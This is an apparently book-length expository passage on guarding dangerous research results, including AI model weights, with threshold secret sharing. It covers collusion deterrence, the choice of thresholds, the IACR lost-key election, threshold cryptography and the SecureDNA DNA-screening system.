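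Innocent people suffer because the judge can't tell which three colluded. Gong and colleagues solve this by allowing only certain groups to open the secret. With seven custodians, they use the groups 123, 145, 167, 256, 346, 357 and 247. Any two custodians belong to exactly one of these groups, so if 1 and 4 report, the judge knows that the third colluder was 5. (Further rules deal with several groups colluding at once.) This fairness has a price:

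| | Any three of seven | Seven chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three that can open the secret | 35 | 7 |
| Fewest absences that can block an opening | 5 | 3 |
| Malicious custodians the rule can tolerate and still deter the rest | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent custodians who may be penalised if two are malicious | 4 | 0 |

I would hesitate to recommend either column to five institutions. The second looks worse for custody because its deterrence is guaranteed only if every custodian is self-interested.

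Proofs of this kind are also unreliable if somebody knows the secret for an innocent reason. A laboratory that kept a copy of the key could "prove" collusion that never happened, and so could anyone who saw the key during an authorised opening.

### When colluders threaten one another

A reward for reporting works only if colluders can't punish the person who claims it. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies "smart collusion", in which the colluders set up their own contract. Each pays in a second deposit, which the contract destroys or redistributes if anyone reports.

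Suppose all three custodians must take part and each would gain $1 million by colluding. Kelkar and colleagues' rule would collect more than that from each custodian in advance, say $1.5 million. If exactly one person reports, they get all three deposits, $4.5 million. If two or more report, everybody loses their deposit and nobody gets a reward.

Collusion is a bad bet without a side contract, because once one custodian reports, the other two have each gained $1 million and lost $1.5 million. The reporter would have to pay each of them $500,000 to cover the difference. A side contract that holds $1 million or less of the reporter's money can't quite do this, because the actual rule sets the first deposits a few dollars higher than these round numbers. If it holds somewhat more, the three can agree that one of them will report and share the reward, which leaves them all better off. If each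 can lock up a little over $3 million, they can instead agree to destroy all of it after any report. The reporter would then lose more than the $3 million gained by reporting, so no one reports.

Kelkar and colleagues prove that colluders with large enough second deposits can defeat any reporting scheme, even if reports are anonymous and identify every colluder. A designer can still make the second deposits expensive. Every extra dollar that custodians each deposit in advance forces colluders to lock up about one more dollar for each of the other colluders. In Kelkar and colleagues' example of a thousand participants who must all collude, an extra $1,000 each protects against second deposits of up to roughly $1 million. With three colluders, the same $1,000 protects only against $2,000, so the method suits large networks much better than a handful of institutions.

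They did find one case in which colluders can't win this way, where servers use a shared key to provide a lasting service and record every request publicly. A customer who gets an unrecorded result can prove it later, so the servers would have to hold that customer's side deposit forever, which few customers would accept. This requires a result that anyone can check against the record, such as a digital signature, and text from a dangerous model carries no such proof.

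### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a custodian would gain G by colluding and has a probability d of losing D because somebody proves it. On average the custodian gains G − dD, so the threat deters someone who cares only about money if

dD > G.

If a custodian's share of the bribe is $2 million and the chance of proof, d, is 10%, the penalty must exceed $20 million. A $1 million deposit would deter the same custodian only from bribes below $100,000. Tracing and rewards for reporting are meant to raise d, but a side contract among the colluders lowers it again. These designs are all theoretical, and none gives a realistic value of d for five institutions.

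Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, trace the comparison between a leak's gain and its expected penalty to the economist Gary Becker, and extend it to leaks that pay repeatedly. If a leaked key brings in $1 million a year forever, discounted at 5% a year, the leak is worth $20 million today. With a 10% chance of proving the leak, the penalty has to reach $200 million to deter it, compared with $10 million for a leak that pays $1 million once. If the leak's total value has no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough.

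Lin and colleagues propose changing keys often, so that each leak exposes only a short period. This works for a stream of new messages but does little for a model, because a buyer who has decrypted the weights no longer needs the key and will pay the colluders for lasting access. They also assume that a leak becomes public and ends the sellers' role, but custodians who sell a model quietly could sell it again.

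A secret can easily be worth more than any deposit. If a government would pay $600 million for a model, three colluders could take $200 million each. Even with a 20% chance that the collusion would be proved, deterring each of them would require a potential loss of more than $1 billion, and no university will deposit that much. Prison adds to the penalty, but the government that buys the model can offer the sellers refuge. Kelkar and colleagues suggest using the deposits to repay the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet, but no payment can recover a leaked model.

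The condition compares the penalty with the custodian's gain, not with the harm to everyone else, so a modest deposit might protect a very dangerous finding that hardly anyone would buy. But if a university puts up the deposit and one of its employees holds the share, the employee can take the bribe while the university loses the money. D therefore has to be what the employee would lose.

### Custodians who act from conviction

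Some custodians would not want money. One might believe that the laboratory is hiding a finding that doctors need, or that nobody should keep a powerful model from the public. For this person, publication is itself the gain, and they may not measure it in money. They may also plan to announce what they did, in which case d is already 1 and better detection would not deter them. A larger penalty helps only if it threatens something they value more than the cause, and some people have accepted prison for a cause.

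In a 3-of-5 scheme, rewarding the first custodian to report collusion can contain one custodian who acts out of conviction, provided the others care about losing their deposits. Two custodians who share a conviction need only one more share, and they can get it without paying the third custodian themselves, by letting that custodian report first and collect the reward.

They still have to approach that third custodian, who may refuse. A refusal is probably the laboratory's best chance of learning about the plan, but snitching schemes don't use it. As Dziembowski and colleagues note, an honest custodian can never produce the proof these schemes need, because the evidence comes from taking part in an illegal reconstruction. The charter should therefore require custodians to report any approach, and say who will investigate when the only evidence is one person's account of a telephone call.

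## How many custodians, and how high a threshold

Custodians who would never sell a share can still misjudge a request, or throw away the envelope with their share in it. The number of custodians, n, and the threshold, k, determine how many such mistakes a scheme can absorb. Four things can go wrong:

- *Wrongful opening*: at least k custodians approve a request they should have refused.
- *Wrongful refusal*: fewer than k custodians approve a request they should have granted.
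- *Theft*: an outsider gets at least k shares.
- *Loss*: fewer than k usable shares remain.

Raising the threshold makes wrongful opening and theft less likely, but wrongful refusal and loss more likely. If each custodian makes a certain mistake with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them make it is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for i from k to n,

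where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Suppose each of five custodians has a 10% chance of approving a bad request. With a threshold of three, the formula gives 10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵, which is 0.00856, or 0.86%.

Only n − k + 1 custodians need to refuse a good request to block it, and losing that many shares loses the secret. In a 4-of-5 scheme, that number is two. The next table assumes that each custodian has a 10% chance of misjudging any request, good or bad. It also assumes that each share has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost by the time anyone needs it, and it considers each danger separately.

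| Threshold (of 5) | Wrongful opening | Theft | Wrongful refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 22.6% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 2.3% | 0.046% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.00003% | 41% | 22.6% |

If half of all requests are bad, a threshold of three makes wrongful openings and wrongful refusals equally likely, which makes sense when the two mistakes are equally bad. Raising the threshold to four adds nine wrongful refusals for every wrongful opening it prevents, and raising it from four to five adds 729. A leaked model could easily be nine times as bad as a year's delay to a good experiment, so a laboratory might reasonably prefer four. Five is much harder to defend on these numbers, and it would also bring a 22.6% chance of losing the model altogether.

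The risks of wrongly granting a request and of losing the secret both grow with the length of custody. If the custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme consider twenty bad requests and judge each one independently, they have a 16% chance of wrongly granting at least one. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost per decade and nobody checks the shares, the chance of losing the secret rises from 0.12% after ten years to 2.3% after thirty. Regular checks reduce the risk of loss, because the custodians can replace a missing share as long as three others remain.

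### One yes, or one no

With a threshold of one, any custodian can open the secret alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

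Bostrom and his co-authors call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When each member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. This can happen even if they are all unbiased and want what is best for the world. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

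In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the action would do one unit of harm and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person has a 16% chance (p) of mistakenly thinking the action would do good. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the earlier formula with k = 1. That chance is about 50% for four people and 58% for five. If three of the five have to agree, it falls to 3.1%, because the decision now depends on the middle estimate instead of the highest.

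A threshold of n causes the opposite problem, because one person can block everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse myth in which Hel agrees to release Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has such a veto. If opening a secret would do one unit of good, five custodians who all had to agree would wrongly keep it closed 58% of the time.

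People who know about the curse can allow for it. A sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate, and a person who can act alone should demand stronger evidence than usual. A custodian with a veto should be more willing than usual to approve, because their refusal matters only if everyone else has said yes, and that agreement is some evidence that the request is sound. But if all five custodians reason like this, nobody may study the request. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one custodian's answer matters only if the other four are evenly split, so there is less reason to adjust it in either direction.

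Bostrom and colleagues concede, against their own argument, that history doesn't clearly favour people who defer to the group. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasises their concession.

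The second answer matters for custody, because custodians may already lean towards refusing. The public would blame them for a leak, but hardly anyone would hear about a useful experiment that never took place. A laboratory that raises the threshold to be careful may therefore make an overcautious group refuse even more good requests. If each custodian refuses a good request 30% of the time instead of 10%, a 3-of-5 scheme refuses 16% of good requests, a 4-of-5 scheme 47% and a 5-of-5 scheme 83%.

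### When custodians fail together

So far we have assumed that custodians make mistakes independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that they all err together, perhaps because a forged safety report convinces them. The chance of wrongful opening in a 3-of-5 scheme is then 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.00856, or about 2.8%, more than three times the earlier figure.

| Scheme | Wrongful opening, independent mistakes | With a 2% chance of a common mistake |
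|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 2.0% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 6-of-11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Neither changing the threshold nor adding custodians can bring the last column below 2%. Liu's scheme with eleven scientists does hardly better than requiring four of five custodians. At this point it's more useful to look for anything that could mislead all the custodians at once.

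A shared mistake can defeat the threshold even if it affects only some of the custodians. If three of the five custodians follow the same adviser, who is wrong 10% of the time, a 3-of-5 scheme will wrongly open the secret 10% of the time, so it is no safer than relying on the adviser alone. If only two share an adviser and the other three each err independently 10% of the time, the secret will be wrongly opened 2.8% of the time.

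Elections provide some evidence of how independent custodians are in practice. Many electronic voting systems encrypt the votes and divide the power to decrypt them among several trustees, so that no official can read individual votes. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira find that trustees rarely understand their duties well, typically all use the same software and often just press the buttons they are told to press.

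In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in the 2022 general election under a threshold scheme. They used devices and software supplied to them, and the election administrator kept the devices in safes. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but officials had also copied the keys to thumb drives in case a device failed, and stored the drives in the same place. A fire there could have destroyed every key, and a burglar would have needed to break into only one building. The stakes were low, with only 113 ballots cast according to the election records, but a laboratory could easily make the same mistake.

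Swiss Post holds four keys for Swiss government elections on machines with four different operating systems, so that a flaw in one system is less likely to expose all the keys. Three of the four are versions of Linux, however, so they have much in common. Benaloh and colleagues note that the expert teams in charge of these machines all seem to work under the authority of Swiss Post. The cantons generate further keys, which may provide the independence that different operating systems cannot.

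Custodians of a dangerous result could fail together in several ways:

| What custodians share | How they could fail together |
|---|---|
| Employer | A manager tells them all to approve, or closes the department that stores their shares |
| Software | One flaw exposes every share, or one altered screen shows everyone a false request |
| Source of advice | One mistaken or forged assessment persuades them all |
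| Jurisdiction | One court orders them all to hand over their shares, or forbids them to use them |

In a 3-of-5 scheme, no employer, program, adviser or country should account for three custodians, because any three can open the secret and any three can block an opening. A 4-of-5 scheme is harder to open, but any two custodians can block an opening. If two of them live in the same country, a court there can keep the secret closed. A laboratory that may want to use the model again therefore needs more variety among its custodians at the higher threshold.

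Custodians' opinions need to vary too. Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. A laboratory that picks five people who share its enthusiasm for a line of research will not get five independent judgements, even if they live on different continents. Discussion can also spread some mistakes while correcting others. As a simple precaution, custodians can write down a provisional answer before they talk to one another.

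### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs some of the main conferences in cryptography, lost the result of its own election in 2025. It used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts every vote. For a demonstration election in 2010, IACR (2010) had named three trustees whose keys would decrypt the result. Helios had also worked in a real election, for which IACR (2022) reported full results from 645 votes.

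The trustees for the 2025 election of three directors and four officers were the members of the election committee, whom IACR (2025) names as Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung. Each had a private key, and Helios needed all three keys to decrypt the result. According to IACR's statement, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, this was meant to ensure that "no two trustees could collude" to determine the outcome or read individual votes.

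Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Two trustees then uploaded their part of the decryption, but Yung had lost his key, which IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The public election page showed which trustee's part was missing, but nobody could supply it, so IACR had to cancel the election.

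IACR started a new election on 21 November, to run until 20 December with the same candidates and voter list. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him. IACR also promised clearer written procedures for managing keys, and changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. The second election apparently worked, because a copy of IACR's board page lists officers whose terms began in 2026.

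These experts knew about threshold schemes but, according to heise online's *WTF*, seem to have thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Benaloh and colleagues had already warned that requiring every key is more fragile than relying on a single key, because losing any one of them prevents a count. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, a scheme with one trustee fails 5% of the time, a 3-of-3 scheme fails 14.3% of the time, and the new rule fails 0.7% of the time.

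Benaloh and colleagues also describe a way to reach the same threshold without any new mathematics. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, so any two trustees together hold all three.

Under either version, two trustees can now read the votes without the third, which is exactly what the old rule was supposed to prevent. Readers of Schneier's blog noticed this in the comments on Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and one of them suggested three out of five instead:

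| Scheme | Trustees needed to collude | Loss, at 5% per key | Theft, at 5% per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 14.3% | 0.013% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Three out of five beats two out of three in every column, but it requires finding two more trustees. It protects less well against theft than the original rule, because a thief can succeed with any of ten groups of three trustees instead of only one.

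IACR recovered because its members could vote again. A laboratory that loses the key to a model might be able to train another one, at great expense, but nobody can repeat measurements from an outbreak that has ended. For some results, though, permanent loss would be much less harmful than a leak, so their owners could reasonably accept a threshold that would be too high for IACR.

A laboratory that requires every custodian's share would have to resist making secret copies. Benaloh and colleagues point out that when a volunteer loses a key, people are likely to blame the organisers and the technology supplier, so both have a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys. If a laboratory requires five out of five shares but secretly keeps a backup of them all, the effective threshold is one, because whoever holds the backup can act alone.

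### Lost, leaked and stolen shares

The first table treated loss and theft as separate dangers, but a burglar who takes the only copy of a share causes both. Eyal's classification of keys as safe, lost, leaked or stolen covers this case.

Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, assigns each key a probability of being safe, lost, leaked (the owner and a thief both have it) or stolen (only the thief has it), then compares every possible rule for combining up to five keys. A rule fails if the owner can't meet it or if a thief can. When two keys have the same probabilities, he finds the owner is sometimes better off ignoring one of them. If a key has a 1% chance of each of the three faults, a single key fails 3% of the time, while requiring both keys or accepting either one fails 4% of the time. A 2-of-3 rule fails only 0.2% of the time, and by the same method a 3-of-5 rule fails about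 0.014% of the time.

Going from an odd number of keys to an even number may add little security. If theft is the only danger, four keys are no more secure than three. With several kinds of fault, a fourth key can help, but the best rule often treats the keys unequally. When loss and leaks are rare and about equally likely, and theft is also possible, the secret should be recoverable with one particular key plus any one of the other three, or with those three together. A dealer could set this up by dividing the secret into five shares, any three of which recover it, and giving two shares to one custodian and one to each of the others.

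The best rule also depends on how shares tend to fail. Eyal compares sets of three keys that each have a 10% chance of some fault:

| Only possible fault | Best rule | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | any one key | 0.1% |
| Leak | all three keys | 0.1% |
| Loss or leak, 5% each | any two keys | 1.45% |
| Theft | any two keys | 2.8% |

A larger group can make up for less careful members. Eyal finds that seven keys, each with a 3% chance of loss, fail roughly ten times less often than three keys with a 1% chance, if every key also has a 1% chance of theft. This is encouraging for a laboratory that can't find many institutions with excellent vaults. But he assumes that faults are independent, and leaves for later work the cases where two keys are stored in one place or two employees defect together. He also says that user studies of how often people lose or leak keys are "critically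 missing", so the 5% figures in this section are only illustrations.

Eyal's model covers only theft and loss because it assumes a single owner who always knows when to open the wallet. A group of custodians also has to decide when to open the secret. Adding a share protects against loss but usually gives one more person a vote, which can make wrongful opening more likely. With a threshold of three, a sixth custodian would let the group recover the secret even after a thief had taken two shares and a fire had destroyed a third. But if each custodian independently misjudges a bad request 10% of the time, a group of six would wrongly open the secret for 1.6% of bad requests, compared with 0.86% for a group of five.

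A laboratory can avoid some of this conflict by counting votes separately from key shares. Suppose a separate archive stores the only copy of the encrypted model and releases it after four of the five custodians have signed their approval, while the key itself needs only three shares. The chance of wrongful opening is then 0.046%, as in a 4-of-5 scheme, but the chance of losing the key is still only 0.12%. A custodian who loses the means of signing can prove their identity and get a new one. The archive could also require approval from people who hold no share, such as representatives of a community that a leak would endanger. Bostrom and colleagues similarly ask whether a vote should include everyone an action would affect, not only those with the power to take it.

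The arrangement still blocks 8.1% of good requests. It also relies on the archive to enforce the fourth approval, because three shares are still enough to reconstruct the secret.

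## Using a secret without reassembling it

A threshold protects a secret only until the first opening, because anyone who copies the reconstructed key can then use it alone.

*Threshold cryptography* lets custodians use a key without ever putting it together. Each custodian uses their share to do part of a calculation, and the parts combine into a result, such as a signature or a decrypted message. The custodians approve only that use and have to take part again for the next one.

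### Signing one message

In Shamir's company cheque example, a machine rebuilds the signing key, so the executives have to trust it not to sign anything else. *Threshold signing* produces the signature without rebuilding the key.

It works well with a type of signature named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. The main part of the signature is the sum

s = r + c · key,

where r is a random number for one use only and c is a number computed from the message. Take the key 42 again, with the original shares of 64, 3 and 53. The custodians choose r together, in the same way that they can choose a key without a dealer. If r is 10, their shares of it might be 12, 16 and 22. For a message with c = 2, each custodian doubles their share of the key and adds their share of r:

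| Custodian | Share of r | Share of the key | Part of the signature (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 64 | 43 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 53 | 31 |

The usual multipliers give 3·43 − 3·22 + 31 = 94, which equals 10 + 2·42. Anyone can check this signature with the public key, but it doesn't reveal 42 to someone who doesn't know r.

The custodians need a new r for each signature. If they used 10 again for a message with c = 5, the second signature would be 26. Subtracting the first signature from the second leaves three times the key, modulo 97, so anyone who saw both could work out that the key is 42.

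Bitcoin developers have been working on a signature scheme of this kind called FROST. Bitcoin Optech (2024), a technical newsletter, reported that Tim Ruffing and Jonas Nick had published a draft protocol, with working code, that lets a group jointly generate FROST keys.

Outsiders see one ordinary signature and can't tell from it which custodians took part. This protects the custodians' privacy but reduces accountability. Under a multi-signature rule, each approver leaves a separate signature, but custodians who sign jointly need another record of who agreed. Each custodian also needs to compute c from a message they have read. Threshold signing would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the signers approved a message they had not understood.

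### Decrypting one item

In *threshold decryption*, custodians decrypt something encrypted with their public key while the private key stays divided. In the earlier example, the private key was 42 and the public key was 25, which is 16⁴² modulo 389. To encrypt the number 10, a sender picks a random number, say 2, and computes 16² = 256 and 25² = 625, which is 236 modulo 389. The sender then multiplies 10 by 236, the mask, to get 2,360, which is 26 modulo 389, and transmits 256 and 26.

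Custodians 1, 2 and 3 each raise 256 to the power of their own share. They get 302, 35 and 208. Because the shares are now exponents, the multipliers 3, −3 and 1 become powers:

302³ · 35⁻³ · 208 = 236 (modulo 389).

The recipient divides 26 by this mask and gets 10. The three numbers remove the mask from this message only. A message encrypted with a different random number has a different mask, so the custodians would have to repeat the procedure to open it.

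Threshold decryption suits a laboratory that keeps several dangerous files. The laboratory can encrypt each file with a separate ordinary key and encrypt each of those keys with the custodians' public key. The custodians can then open one file without exposing the others. The recipient gets that whole file, though, and can keep it. This method protects the custodians' private key from the recipient, but it does not control what happens to the file afterwards.

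### Computing an answer

Custodians can answer some questions about a stored file without reassembling it. For example, investigators may only need to know whether a sequence from an outbreak matches one in custody. Using *secure multi-party computation*, which colluding custodians can also use to conceal their collusion, the custodians can compute the answer from their shares of the stored sequence and reveal only whether the two match.

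Adding two divided numbers is easy, since each custodian adds their own two shares. Multiplying is harder because if each number lies on a straight line, so that two shares recover it, the product lies on a parabola and needs three. The custodians must then exchange messages to get back to a straight line before they continue. These exchanges make long calculations slow and running a whole AI model this way very expensive.

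The methods differ mainly in what the recipient gets:

| Method | What the recipient gets | What stays divided |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | the whole secret | nothing |
| Threshold signing | a signature on one message | the signing key |
| Threshold decryption | one decrypted item | the private key, and with it access to other items |
| Secure multi-party computation | the result, and whatever it implies | the secret inputs |

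Threshold cryptography protects the key from non-custodians who could otherwise access it during an authorised use, including the people who run the machines. It does not stop three custodians from ignoring the procedure and reconstructing the key.

### A hash that needs two servers

A keyed hash is a fingerprint computed from an input and a secret key. It is useful for checking something against a confidential list. An ordinary hash would not hide short entries, because anyone could find them by hashing guesses. A keyed hash prevents this for people without the key, but whoever applies the key could still guess the entries.

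A group of servers can apply a divided key together without seeing it or the input. The following example uses a key of 7, divided among three servers so that any two are enough. The formula is f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11, which gives shares of 10, 2 and 5. The hash of an input is the input raised to the power 7, modulo 23. (The exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11 because 4¹¹ leaves 1 modulo 23.) A client wants the hash of 4:

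1. The client picks a random number, 2, and raises 4 to that power. This *blinds* the input, turning it into 16. The client sends 16 to servers 1 and 2.
2. Each server raises 16 to the power of its share. Server 1 computes 16¹⁰, which leaves 13, and server 2 computes 16², which leaves 3.
3. The client combines the replies. For servers 1 and 2 on a straight line, the multipliers are 2 and −1, so the client needs 13² divided by 3. The square leaves 8, and dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 8, since 3·8 = 24. The result is 64, which leaves 18.
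4. The client removes the blinding by raising 18 to the power 6, because 2·6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The answer is 8.

Calculating 4⁷ directly gives 16,384, which also leaves a remainder of 8. But nobody did that calculation, and the number 7 never appeared on any machine.

The servers saw only 16. Ten different inputs could have produced it, each with exactly one blinding number from 1 to 10, so a server can't learn from it which of the ten the client had. The client saw 13 and 3, but with numbers of realistic size it couldn't work out the shares from them, because that would require solving the discrete logarithm problem.

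### How SecureDNA screens orders

SecureDNA, a free service launched in late 2022, uses this method to check orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies or make it on benchtop machines, and somebody could try to obtain part of a dangerous pathogen by either route. The service compares each order with a list of hazards that neither its servers nor its customers should be able to read. The orders must also be kept private because they may contain trade secrets.

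Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), including Shamir, describe the design in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. It divides the key among several *keyservers* using Shamir's scheme. In their illustration, any three of five keyservers can compute a hash, so two can fail without interrupting the service. They rejected keeping the key on a single server because anyone who broke into it could recover both the orders and the list, and DNA synthesis around the world would stop if it went offline.

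The company or machine that makes the DNA, called the synthesizer, splits an order into short overlapping pieces. The keyservers help it hash each piece, as in the example with 4. In SecureDNA's version, the servers apply the multipliers before they reply, which saves the synthesizer some work, but if one of the chosen servers doesn't respond, it has to start again with another group. The synthesizer then sends the finished hashes to a separate database server, which compares them with the hashes of the listed hazards and accepts the order, denies it or issues an alert.

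Each party should learn very little. The keyservers receive only blinded numbers. The database server learns roughly how long the order is, whether parts of it match earlier orders, and which hidden entries it matches, if any. A dishonest operator could copy the database server's whole table of hashes, but couldn't test any guess about what they stand for without help from the keyservers.

The design also includes regular share refreshes and lets the operators change the key without going back to the readable list. To change the key from 7 to 10 in the small example, they would raise every stored hash to the power 3, because 7·3 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11. The stored 8 becomes 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 6, as does 4¹⁰. In the design, the servers do this conversion without revealing the exponent, here 3, to anyone.

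Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) from over 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%. About 6 million of the base pairs came from DNA that stored computer data and had no biological purpose, and the system flagged none of them. Every denied gene came from something closely related to the hazard it matched, so the team reported no random false alarms.

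The result depends on counting the denial of an order for a close relative of a listed hazard as correct, which seems reasonable, although some of those customers were probably doing legitimate work. It shows that the system rarely denies orders for harmless DNA. The team used other test sets to check that the system caught known hazards. Neither kind of test provides much evidence about whether an attacker could read the list.

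The trial is also good evidence that threshold cryptography can be practical. Screening an order of typical length took less time than most web pages take to load. The prototype could handle ten billion base pairs a year for about $8,000, and the team estimated that $50,000 of hardware would be enough for all the DNA synthesised in the world over the next five years. However, SecureDNA only needs its keyservers to raise numbers to a power, which takes little computation.

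### What the independent analysis found

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined the system that SecureDNA was running. The written descriptions were not detailed enough, so the researchers worked out much of its operation from about 64,000 lines of source code. They also used software to search for logical flaws in how the parties communicate.

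Sherman and colleagues did not break the cryptography, and they thought the blinding protected customers' orders well. Their main finding was that a server couldn't reliably authenticate the synthesizer connecting to it, although the synthesizer could check that the server was real. This weakened the limits on how many queries each synthesizer could send. They rated the risk as low, and an attacker would first have had to corrupt one of the servers or set up a fake one. SecureDNA adopted their fix, about five lines of code, in version 1.1.0.

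Control of the key is harder to correct. Baum and colleagues had planned for the keyservers to generate it jointly. At the time of the analysis, the SecureDNA Foundation still generated it centrally, and the shares were not yet being refreshed. The foundation also created the certificates the parties use to recognise one another and released the software they all used. Sherman and colleagues call the foundation the "singular root of trust". Like any dealer, it may have kept a copy of the key.

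SecureDNA told the reviewers that a future update would change how it generated the key, and that it could replace the key and rebuild the table instead of refreshing the shares. Replacing the key limits the damage from a slow theft, but each new key gives the foundation another chance to keep a copy. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2026) presented a shorter version of the analysis at a security conference that February, and it still lists both features as missing from the system they had reviewed.

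It also matters who runs the keyservers. In the 2024 trial, SecureDNA ran the prototype's three keyservers itself, all on Amazon's cloud service. Sherman and colleagues describe the later system as a network of independent authorities. If so, SecureDNA can no longer simply log in to three keyservers, though it could still have the key it originally generated.

In their conference slides, Sherman and colleagues nonetheless call SecureDNA "the most promising screening system". A custodian could fix most of its weaknesses with better procedures, and hardly any other screening service has had this sort of outside examination.

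### Who knows the list

Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" knows the readable list of hazards. Sherman and colleagues instead describe the goal as keeping the list secret from everyone except the curator, the party that adds its entries.

The two descriptions fit different stages of the project. The designers imagine many scientists each adding a hazard they discovered. A scientist would hash the new entry with the keyservers' help and send only the hash to the database. Nobody would then know any entry but their own. Baum and colleagues therefore treat the curator as an abstract role, not an organisation.

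In the system they tested, however, every entry was a publicly known hazard, and SecureDNA's staff kept the list up to date by following the news and the scientific literature. Whoever chose the entries could presumably read them. Even the planned procedure for hazards that are not yet public would reveal each new entry to one approved curator, as well as to the researcher who reported it. If the same curator approved them all, that person would know every secret on the list. Sherman and colleagues' reading is more accurate for the system as it has run.

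SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that the secrecy of the hazard list was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for the few new ones not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that a much simpler system would do if the list did not have to be secret. Both positions are defensible, but only the unpublished entries resemble a dangerous finding in custody, and there is little experience of protecting those.

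### What repeated answers reveal

Even if nobody can read the list, every answer reveals something about it. A synthesizer learns from each denial or acceptance whether the order contained a listed hazard.

In the small example, a client could learn the complete list by asking about all ten possible inputs. SecureDNA's shortest pieces of DNA are 30 letters long, and each letter can be one of four, so there are 4³⁰ possible pieces, or about a billion billion. Trying them all would have taken the prototype over a hundred million years, even at its full capacity of ten billion base pairs a year. But someone who already suspects a particular entry can confirm it with one question.

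The divided key makes these limits possible. A thief who had the key and the table of hashes could test guesses on their own computers, as fast as they liked. Without the key, they have to ask three keyservers about every guess, and the keyservers can count the questions and stop answering. (A large quantum computer would remove this protection, since it could work out the key from one input and its hash. SecureDNA's team doubts that any quantum-proof replacement would be fast enough.)

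Counting works only if the keyservers can identify who is making each request, so the flaw in authentication mattered. When Sherman and colleagues raised it, SecureDNA replied that it relied mainly on monitoring with unpublished software, and that its servers now enforced limits as well. Sherman and colleagues accepted that monitoring gives real protection, but warned that it is expensive and hard to keep up for many years. Custody of a dangerous result could easily outlast the team monitoring the logs.

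The blinding also prevents the keyservers from seeing what they are hashing, so they can limit how many requests they answer each day but can't refuse one because its content is suspicious. This is a sensible tradeoff for a company with trade secrets to protect. But custodians who have to judge whether a request is safe would have to approve a general rule in advance instead of giving informed agreement to each use. If they read every request, the askers lose their privacy and the custodians can handle far fewer requests.

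The detail of each answer matters as well as the number of answers. One yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so twenty can narrow about a million down to one. Twenty such answers would leave a 32-byte key safe, but ten could reveal a finding that consists of choosing the right method from a thousand candidates. Longer answers reveal more. When SecureDNA denies an order, it normally reports which part matched and why the match is dangerous, because customers want to know. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that it treats newly discovered hazards differently.

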